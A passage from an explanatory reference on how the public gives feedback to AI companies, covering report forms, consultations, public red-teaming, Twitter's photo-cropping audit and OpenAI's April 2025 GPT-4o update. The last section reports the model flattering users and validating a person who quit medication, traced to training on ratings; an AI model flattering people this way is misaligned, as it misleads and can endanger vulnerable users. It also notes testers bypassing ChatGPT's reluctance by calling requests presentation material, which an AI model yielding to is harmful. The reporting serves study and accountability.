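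One click in these channels is both a complaint and a donation of training data, which makes it co-articulation in Marres's sense. The donation gives cautious users a reason to complain somewhere else. Someone who posts a screenshot on X makes the bad answer fully public, but she decides what to show and can crop out the rest of the conversation.

### Who gets an answer

People can also report policy violations or illegal content through OpenAI's *Report Content* web form. According to its instructions, they should expect a message confirming receipt. If OpenAI takes action over a policy violation, it promises to notify the content's owner, but it does not promise to notify the person who reported it.

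The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this form in September 2025. Its researchers set up an account for an imaginary 13-year-old in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. To get past the model's reluctance, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one and watched the account's inbox for two weeks. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a single reply, which arrived after seven days and didn't identify which report it was about.

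This was a small test by a critic of the company, and all the reports came from one account. OpenAI may have acted on some of them without replying, but a teenager who had sent them in earnest could not have known that. CCDH then published its results. This appears to fit the first expectation, but a campaign group testing a form probably intends to publish whatever happens.

OpenAI's community forum allows more open exchanges. In *Just trying to help report errors*, Toddd complained about an error message that sent people looking for a way to report wrongly blocked requests without linking to a form. Another user explained the correct route. A reply, apparently from staff, confirmed it, agreed that the process was confusing and promised to pass the complaint on. Anyone with the same problem could read the whole exchange, but would have learned nothing from another user's thumbs-down on the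 error.

Some people affected by a chatbot never use it, and these third parties were Dewey's main concern. A plumber might lose work because ChatGPT tells potential customers that he has a criminal record. He can't rate an answer in somebody else's conversation. If a customer shares the conversation through a public link, the plumber can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* The web form doesn't mention needing an account either. But he has to find out about the answer first, and most conversations stay private.

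The form also limits complaints to content that may break OpenAI's policies or the law. OpenAI asks people who allege illegality to name the specific law if they can, and warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. The plumber might be able to provide this with some help, but someone who thinks that OpenAI's policy is itself wrong has no violation to report and needs a channel for commenting on the rules.

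### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI opened a feedback channel in May 2024, when it published the first version of its Model Spec and invited comments until 22 May. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article from that month, noted that the company had not said whether or how it would use the comments. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version incorporated feedback on the first. The comment form has since closed, according to OpenAI's page *The Model Spec Feedback*.

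Anthropic had already let members of the public write rules for a model in 2023. The company trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles for how it should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. A model trained on the resulting constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own, and it performed tasks equally well.

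Polis doesn't let participants reply to each other, but they can submit new ideas and see whether others support them. This gives a group some control over what it discusses, which rating buttons don't. The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI consulted a similar number of people in 2025 by a different method. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own criteria. They did not read or comment on the Model Spec.

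To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preferences in training, which probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect those preferences rather than what the Model Spec requires.

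OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that people wanted ChatGPT to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that the automated method missed. But reading every response by hand would not work with many more participants.

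OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, including a clarification about political discourse, and put off or rejected others. The website LLMBase describes two that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred for further research and product work.

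OpenAI reasonably argues that someone comparing four versions of a political campaign message is unlikely to consider what would happen if thousands of campaigns used the same tool. But OpenAI designed the exercise to have participants compare answers to one prompt at a time, then overruled them partly because they hadn't considered the wider effects. It could have described those effects and asked again. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the researchers had understood the participants correctly.

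The second expectation was that the format limits what people can ask for, and the consultation broadly supports this. Participants could say much more than a thumbs-down allows, and their answers led to changes in written rules, which is level 5 on this reference's scale. But they could not easily raise subjects that OpenAI's prompts left out, such as whether the company should keep old models available or whether somebody else should write the rules. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, which users cannot override.

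OpenAI has continued to work with the same data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 prompts, after removing unusable ones. Unlike a ranking, the criteria include reasons for a preference. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another was to include the Islamic context.

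Hitzig and colleagues produced two versions of the dataset. The full version keeps such conflicts. The shorter one keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the group's dominant views. A company that wanted a simple test for its models would probably find the shorter version more convenient, but minority views would then disappear.

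In a follow-up study testing whether the criteria predicted people's choices, 982 participants ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. The criteria therefore give a rough idea of what a group prefers but predict individual choices poorly.

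Participants in the original study couldn't see the criteria others had written, so they couldn't support, amend or object to them. This sample of the public didn't form a public in Marres's sense, because its members had no chance to discover a shared problem. People using Polis came somewhat closer to forming one.

Meta has let people discuss questions with one another in small online groups through its Community Forums, which it ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and others. The first, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants and dealt with generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Google researchers have held discussions with groups that technology companies have historically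 overlooked in the United States.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks these experiments have proved enough and that companies now lack the will to go further. Gardels quotes her appeal to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. She points out that a small team at Anthropic wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts but not from users. She also advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which in 2023 funded ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build ways of consulting the public. She thinks the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do.

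Anthropic can reach many people. In 2025 its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But it asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, which is closer to market research than to a vote on the rules. Landemore's case for bigger consultations is also less well supported than her criticism of the companies. The 2023 experiment showed that principles from 1,000 people could produce a less biased model, but it didn't test whether principles from a million would produce a better one.

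OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes since the first version to public feedback, gathered from forms, public criticism and OpenAI's own consultations. Public criticism would include unsolicited feedback. But the article doesn't match particular changes to particular sources, so readers can't tell whether a critical Reddit thread, for example, ever altered a rule. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, so outsiders depend on someone at the company to take up their argument.

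Publishing the rules still helps people complain effectively. OpenAI argues that it lets people tell a bug from a feature, and xAI gave its critics a similar way to check Grok's behavior when it began publishing the model's prompts in 2025. The Welsh speaker from Cardiff can report a fault if a published rule requires ChatGPT to answer in the user's language. Without such a rule, she is asking for a new policy, which OpenAI can more easily treat as a matter of taste.

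### What lab staff said stood in the way

Before most of these consultations, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, asked people in the industry why AI companies did so little of this work. Between September 2022 and January 2023, they interviewed nine people working at AI companies and three outside experts. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues, but most still struggled to describe examples from their own companies. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, usually experts in a field rather than ordinary members of the public.

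Cost was one obstacle. Companies have to build relationships with people before they need anything from them, and many staff had no training in this. One interviewee was interested in doing more but gave higher priority to making language models truthful. It was also unclear who was responsible for participation. Projects depended on individuals who had little contact with others doing similar work and who could be at odds with the rest of the company.

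Staff also worried about exploiting participants, especially those from marginalised groups. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the people they had consulted. Secrecy was another obstacle. Companies saw little benefit in publishing what they had learned, and one interviewee thought that methods might count as intellectual property. OpenAI did, however, release its 2025 data.

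The interviewee who described being sent back for a different answer also doubted that outside criticism had much effect, saying that five years of hostile headlines about the technology industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". This is one opinion from one large company, given before chatbots had become a crowded consumer market in which users could easily switch. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a company must respond to bad publicity. On this view, a company would respond when customers started to leave, as Hirschman's account predicts.

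General-purpose models were also hard to discuss because they can help with things as different as tax returns, homework and grief. Product teams got clear comments when they showed people a particular tool and asked about it. But when one interviewee brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, the discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't see much use in it.

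Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest getting around this by holding workshops with people in a particular field, such as education, healthcare or journalism. Nurses could discuss what they want from a chatbot on a ward, and whether they want one there at all. This would give the conversation a context and raise the question of purpose, which feedback on individual answers leaves out. It would also be slow and expensive, and somebody would have to turn the nurses' conclusions into instructions that a training team could use. Cooper and Zafiroglu admit they have no ready solution to these problems. They also doubt that discussing a model's outputs, however well companies organise it, would shift much power away from the companies.

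### Public red-teaming and two kinds of feedback

Companies also invite the public to look for faults. Red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, began as a job for security specialists. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, red-teamed models from several leading AI companies at an event that the White House had promoted. A competition called Adversarial Nibbler, which started in July 2023, asked the public to find prompts that caused image generators to produce harmful pictures.

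Researchers who study these events distinguish between instrumental and deliberative feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a company improve its system. For example, a tester finds a prompt that produces a racist image, and the company adds it to a dataset and measures how often the next version fails on it. This narrows a broad concern to a problem engineers can work on. Deliberative feedback uses one bad answer to start a broader discussion of what people want from the technology and how to hold its makers to account. That discussion is valuable in itself because it is part of what makes oversight public.

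In February 2024, organisers in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, held an event that combined red-teaming with conversations about how AI might be used in Black communities. At the same event, a participant could find a fault that a developer would want to fix and discuss with neighbours whether they wanted the product in their children's school.

Neither kind of feedback is better than the other. People who want a chatbot to stop inventing medicine doses need instrumental feedback that works, and a long discussion about power would only delay the repair. But companies are much better equipped to receive instrumental feedback. They can count thumbs-down clicks, add failed prompts to a test and compare scores between versions. Users discuss wider questions on Reddit and OpenAI's forums, but Cooper and Zafiroglu found no clear route from those discussions into development.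 If the neighbours in Greenwood decided against the chatbot in the school, a developer could still use the faults they had found to improve it.

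## Users' tests of Twitter's photo-cropping model, 2020–2021

In September 2020, users of Twitter (now X) invented a way to test the model that the site used to crop photos, and they ran the tests in public. If an image was too tall or wide for the timeline, Twitter showed only part of it as a preview, and people had to click to see the rest.

Twitter first used face detection to choose the crop, but it made too many errors, according to KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it*. In 2018 the company switched to a model that predicted saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of an image. Such models learn from recordings of people's eye movements. According to Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra's *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), the model scored each point on a grid laid over the photo. Another program then trimmed the width or height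 to keep the highest-scoring point in view, or cropped to the centre if the scores on the left and right were almost the same.

Only the highest score determined the crop. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.50, for example, the preview would show the first face every time anyone posted that image. When a tiny difference in scores leads to an all-or-nothing choice like this, Yee and colleagues call it "argmax bias."

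### A test anyone could run

On Friday 18 September, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture from a video call to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He flipped the image so that the two men changed sides, but the preview still showed only him.

The next day, the programmer Tony Arcieri posted "a horrible experiment". He had made two long images with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end, Barack Obama at the other and a white strip between them, reversing the order in the second image. The faces were too far apart to fit in one preview, and both previews showed McConnell. When people wondered whether McConnell's red tie was the reason, a new test with the ties swapped gave the same result. Höppner (2020) reports in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* that Obama appeared only after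 Arcieri inverted the picture's colours.

Others tried different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined in to explain that the model didn't use face recognition. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) points out that a static screenshot can't convey this experiment, because the preview is the result. Anyone scrolling past could see which face the preview showed, open the full image to check that both were there, and post another pair.

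Reversing the order and swapping the ties ruled out position and ties as the cause. But each test still compared two particular photographs, which might also differ in lighting or expression. Höppner's outlet, DW, tested photos of the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, then of the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, and the preview cut out the white man both times. Another user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos on a white background, and the crop favoured Black faces.

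Twitter's earlier evidence was also weak. The company told Arcieri that its tests before launch had found no racial or gender bias, but The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm* reports that Twitter soon accepted the tests hadn't gone far enough. In those tests, described in Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff joined two faces in random order and recorded which scored higher, 200 times for each pair of groups. With 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result seven percentage points above or below 50%, so a modest bias could go unnoticed.

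### What Twitter measured

Yee, a research engineer on Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's owner), woke on the Monday to many messages from colleagues about the posts. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) describes the four-month investigation that followed.

Yee and colleagues used photos of celebrities whose gender and ethnicity appear in the public database Wikidata. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men in all six possible pairings. For each pairing they drew 10,000 random pairs of photos, joined them side by side and recorded which person had the top score. A model with no preference would pick each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarises the results:

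| Comparison | Group the crop favoured | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The margin of error is about one point, but it covers only the random choice of pairs. The collection had just 213 photos of white women, so each appeared in about 47 pairs per comparison. A different set of photos might have given somewhat different figures.

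The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but their most striking examples made it look much larger than it was. If 1,000 people had each tested a random pair of white and Black men from this collection, about 520 previews would have shown the white man and 480 the Black man. Two results in a row like DW's would turn up nearly a quarter of the time. People are also probably more likely to share a shocking preview than a dull one, so viral examples are a poor guide to how often the model chose each face.

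The cause remains uncertain. When Yee and colleagues scored the photos separately instead of joining them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, so the rest of the image affected the scores. They suggest that lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in the celebrity photos, which would also fit the 92-trial result on white backgrounds. They call this explanation speculative, and they didn't check whether the eye-tracking data contributed.

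Users had also complained that crops focused on women's bodies. In a sample of 100 photos of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and those focused on things like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent study of cropping by Twitter, Google and Apple, also examined this complaint with full-body photos taken in front of logos. It reports racial and gender biases in a separate test with grids of three faces.

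### Taking the choice away from the model

Yee and colleagues argue that equal percentages wouldn't have solved the problem. What it means to crop a darker-skinned person out of a photo depends on whether the post is about software engineers or criminals, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. A crop of a woman's body can also be demeaning even if a number on her shirt caused it, since viewers don't know that. They conclude that users should control how their photos appear.

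They compared several ways of doing this. Users could choose the focal point themselves, which would give them full control but take effort. Twitter could show the whole image, which needs no prediction model but makes very long pictures hard to read. Twitter could also choose a point at random, favoring higher-scoring points. The highest-scoring point would then not always be chosen, but previews would be unpredictable and users would still have no say.

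Twitter began moving towards user control before the study was finished. On 1 October 2020, less than two weeks after Madland's post, it promised that most photos would look the same in a tweet as they had when the user was writing it. It started testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and introduced them for all iPhone and Android users in May, when it also published the study. It made the same change on its website in November, although Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021) notes that pictures in tweets embedded on other sites were still cropped.

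This order of events suggests that the posts led to the promise and that the study later supplied the evidence and a fuller justification. News organisations reported the story within days, so it is impossible to separate the influence of the posts from that of the press. But Twitter repeatedly credited its users, and Yee and colleagues trace their research questions to users' concerns.

### The bounty and the end of the team

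Yee thought the study was too narrow, especially in reducing race to Black and white, and wanted a formal way for people to submit concerns about algorithms. Rumman Chowdhury, who had become the team's director during the investigation, proposed a contest modelled on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Twitter (2021) announced the contest as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone who registered could examine the cropping model and its code and submit an assessment of the harm the model might cause.

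The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021). The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the model favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners showed that it rarely selected people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic in memes.

The team judged the entries with a scoring system that gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this would discourage research on harms to small groups, such as trans people. The scoring system is a clear example of codification in Marres's sense, because it defined what counted as a good contribution, whereas in September 2020 users had decided for themselves what was worth testing. The staff partly made up for this by adding honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

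Chowdhury hoped the contest would become a permanent programme, but Twitter had announced it as a one-off. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. About a week later, it fired all but one member of the team, and the last left that November, according to Business Insider. Nobody from the team remained to investigate new complaints, though photos could stay uncropped without it. Gizmodo (2022) found posts from around half a dozen members about losing their jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that other technology companies were also cutting their ethics teams.

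### Everyday algorithm auditing

An algorithm audit involves repeatedly querying a system and using its outputs to work out how it behaves and what effects it might have (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2022). Researchers or other specialists usually organise audits. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues use that term for cases in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it in their daily lives. Somebody notices a problem and tells others, people propose and test explanations, and sometimes the company changes the system, though some audits stop earlier.

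Shen and colleagues argue that these audits work best when people can build on one another's findings, have somewhere to discuss them and can test the system themselves. Twitter offered all three, since people were discussing the model on the platform where it ran. Users also bring experience that developers may lack. One company spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, then learned after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

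An earlier complaint about the same cropping model shows how much the outcome depends on other people joining in. In January 2019, the news site VentureBeat tweeted an article about four AI researchers, one of them Chowdhury, with a picture of two women and two men. The preview cut off both women's heads but neither of the men's. Few people ran further tests, and Twitter made no change. Shen and colleagues leave the difference in response unexplained, though they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020.

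Their other cases suggest that discussion is better at attracting attention than at bringing about change. Business owners used Yelp's forums to investigate their suspicion that the site hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They attracted wide publicity but never proved the bias, and their lawsuits failed. Users of Booking.com found that even the lowest ratings gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. They could communicate only through hotel reviews and got little publicity, yet the company later lowered the minimum score to 1.

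The type of fault may explain some of this. One guest could demonstrate the Booking.com problem with a single review. Shen and colleagues similarly point out that one example of Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas" was enough to show that the system needed fixing. A claim that a model favours one group requires comparisons across many cases, so Arcieri's images were a good reason to do the larger study but not the conclusive proof they appeared to be.

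### Whether the theory or the low cost explains the outcome

Removing the model from most photo previews counts as level 5 on this reference's scale, because Twitter decided that a model shouldn't choose how to crop photos. But in May 2021, the company was still using the model for tweets with several images.

The case fits poorly with two of the four expectations drawn from Marres. One was that low-effort formats would lead to shallow changes, but posting a pair of photos took minutes and helped bring about a deep one. The other was that the format would limit what people could ask for. With only a pair of faces, users could ask whom the model favored, but not whether a model should choose at all, and Twitter answered both questions. Users could add words to their pictures, though, and Twitter staff were willing to look beyond the test results.

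The case better fits the expectation that publics form where feedback channels fail. Yee's wish for a formal way to submit concerns suggests that Twitter had no suitable channel, but Madland came across the problem by accident, not after an official complaint had gone unanswered. The case most clearly fits the expectation that one act serves several purposes. Posting a photo was ordinary use of Twitter, a test of its model and a public accusation, and it gave the company what Chowdhury called "free labor".

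Removing the crop was a deeper change than repairing the model, but it was also easier, which helps to explain why Twitter chose it. Showing the whole photo required no model. To make the existing model fairer, engineers would have had to find the cause of the bias, retrain the model and test it again, with no guarantee of success.

But the ease of removing the crop doesn't explain why Twitter acted when it did. Twitter could have removed it just as easily after the complaint about the women's heads in January 2019, and it acted only when many more people joined in. Removing the crop also had a drawback, because Twitter had introduced it to fit more tweets on the screen. It took almost 14 months from users' first tests to remove the crop from both the apps and the website.

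## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise almost anything people told it. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery. People noticed the fault within days, whereas Twitter's photo-cropping model had been in use for two years when users tested it. OpenAI had helped to create the fault by training GPT-4o on users' ratings.

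### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and ended the next day. OpenAI's release note, which BGR reproduced, mentioned better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how ChatGPT responded. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". He also admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively, and promised a fix. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reported this admission on Saturday.

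Complaints multiplied over the weekend. On Sunday Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and late that night staff edited the system prompt. The full rollback started on Monday, and by Tuesday free users had the earlier version back. Altman said paying users would get it soon. On this reference's scale, the prompt edit was a level 2 change and the rollback was level 3.

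*A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that OpenAI replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had blamed the old prompt and called the new one an "antidote", so Willison suspected the line about vibes. OpenAI later confirmed that this line wasn't the cause, and other observers recalled seeing it well before the update. For several days, the public had correctly identified the fault but had the wrong explanation for it, partly because of posts by OpenAI's own staff.

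OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, on 29 April, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, on 2 May, it named a new reward signal and described how the update had passed its release tests.

### What people posted

One of the best-known posts came from a Reddit user who had asked ChatGPT about selling "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. As Willison recounts, ChatGPT called the plan genius, and the user wrote in the post's title that it had recommended investing $30,000. The user also shared the prompt, so other people could try it.

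Josh Whiton posted an exchange in which he asked ChatGPT, in misspelled and ungrammatical English, about his IQ. ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him with most people "almost insults" the quality of his mind. The post was persuasive because any reader could see that his question gave no grounds for the estimate.

Other posts were more alarming. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which someone claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", and ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged them. The account @AISafetyMemes posted a message from an imaginary person who claimed to have stopped taking medication and left a family that was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

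The person in that example was invented, and a journalist who entered the same text got a more measured reply. The screenshot may still be genuine, since a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the journalist may have been using the corrected prompt. But the different replies show that a single screenshot is weak evidence of how often a model behaves in a certain way.

Some complaints came from ordinary use. VentureBeat (2025) quotes a man whose non-technical sister was finding ChatGPT hard to trust because it kept validating her. A Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT was now telling a friend with relationship problems that every negative thought was correct. The post also urged people to run AI on their own computers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, shared a screenshot of it. The post both warned about ChatGPT and argued for an alternative,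 which fits Marres's idea of co-articulation. OpenAI responded to the warning. Noshin (2026) used similar Reddit discussions to study how people experience and respond to flattery from chatbots.

Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit shortly after the rollback. She said some users had enjoyed the update's outgoing, emoji-filled style and found it useful for brainstorming, while others thought it cringeworthy (VentureBeat, 2025).

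### How ratings produced flattery

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI hasn't published the signals' weights, but invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose someone asks whether to put her savings into a café that serves only soggy cereal. The main signal has a weight of 1 and scores a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals have a weight of 0.5 each. One is based on ratings and scores the same answers 0.5 and 0.9. The other happens to favour warm answers and scores them 0.5 and 0.8.

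| Signals used in training | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and ratings | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Main signal and warmth | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| All three | 1.40 | 1.45 |

Either new signal alone narrows the candid answer's lead without reversing it, so a team that tested the changes separately would see no problem. Together they give the flattering answer the higher score, and training starts to make such answers more likely, even though the main signal is unchanged and still favours the candid answer by 0.3. The other real changes may not have been reward signals at all, but they could still have pushed the model towards flattery in a similar way. For example, OpenAI found that the memory feature made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

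Ratings favour flattery partly because of who gives them. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT's buttons collect judgements only from the person who wrote the prompt. The would-be café owner is badly placed to judge praise of her own plan, whereas a stranger reading the two answers has nothing at stake.

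Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a model to predict these clicks, much as Han and colleagues did with hearts at Meta. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to raise whichever is easiest to raise, and agreeing with people is easier than being right. He also suspects that people mostly click thumbs-down in frustration, and wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If he is right, the positive ratings came from an unusual group of users.

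Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks in this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. That may overstate how new the practice was, because OpenAI had described ratings in its first explanation as a regular part of how it teaches its models. It is safer to say that this particular signal was new.

### Why the release tests missed it

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and chose a handful for A/B testing. A version known internally as HH clearly won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

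The Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, thought HH praised users too much and tried too often to prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. Either way, the company had some warning but released HH because its metrics were good.

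None of those numbers measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests covered it, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models were already supposed to act like "a firm sounding board" and not like a sponge that hands out praise, but the company had no way to check whether a new model followed that rule.

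The journalist Kelsey Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests and then angered Coca-Cola drinkers. She argued that a flattering answer wins a single comparison, but people grow sick of flattery when every answer contains it. This explains how testers could like a model that users then mocked. It fits less well with the finding that people came back to HH more often. Perhaps the test was too short for them to tire of the flattery, or perhaps most people did like the model and only a minority complained.

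### How much the posts mattered

Private ratings therefore helped cause the flattery. People who clicked thumbs-up were reacting to single answers, as were those who tapped hearts at Meta. Public posts made the pattern visible, because people could read screenshots about IQ, religion and novelty gifts one after another and see the same flattery in unrelated conversations. Marres, following Dewey, gives media this role of making patterns visible.

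The rating buttons also failed in the sense described in the first expectation, because a click on one reply can't convey a complaint about a pattern across replies. But people started posting so quickly that few can have tried the official channel and given up on it before posting.

It is less certain that the posts caused the rollback, since staff were also watching other signals that weekend. OpenAI hasn't said how much thumbs-down clicks, emails, usage data and posts on X each contributed to the decision. Its own testers had also noticed something wrong before any user did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Futurism, thought the company hadn't grasped the extent of the problem until people complained on Reddit and Twitter, but he was judging from outside the company.

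There are two reasons to think the posts mattered a good deal. First, the measurements OpenAI relied on most had favoured HH. Unless ratings and return visits turned sharply within two days, which is possible, they would have been a reason to keep it. Staff needed other evidence to overrule them, and written complaints were the most obvious source. Second, OpenAI decided to withdraw HH on Sunday, before VentureBeat's report on Monday and Nolan's in Fortune on Tuesday. Those reports can't have prompted the decision, though the press may have affected how fully the company explained itself.

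OpenAI's decision to withdraw HH also counts against the simplest version of Hirschman's account, in which companies respond because customers are leaving. In OpenAI's tests, HH had made people more likely to return, which suggested that it would increase use. The company may still have feared for its reputation or expected people to leave later.

### What the posts left alone

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had just complained were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go further back because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to using GG, and the outcry died down.

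This supports the second expectation, that a format limits what people can ask for. Screenshots are good for exposing praise so absurd that a stranger laughs at it, but milder flattery spread over weeks of conversation makes a dull screenshot. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later models to flatter people more skilfully.

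Those who believed the flattery were also unlikely to complain about it. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The senders were not reporting a fault, but their emails led Altman to ask colleagues to investigate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute these cases to the April update alone. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and ratings and viral posts were unlikely to reveal this harm because both depend on users recognising a bad answer.

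### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix, and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI promised to change its training, its release tests and what it tells users.

| Promise in April or May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for flattery before release | GPT-5's system card, published that August, included flattery scores |
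| Let concerns about behaviour block a launch | Outsiders can't easily check this, since companies seldom announce launches they have stopped |
| Announce even subtle updates | Release notes in 2026 recorded small changes to prompts and settings |
| Offer several default personalities | By November 2025 users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |
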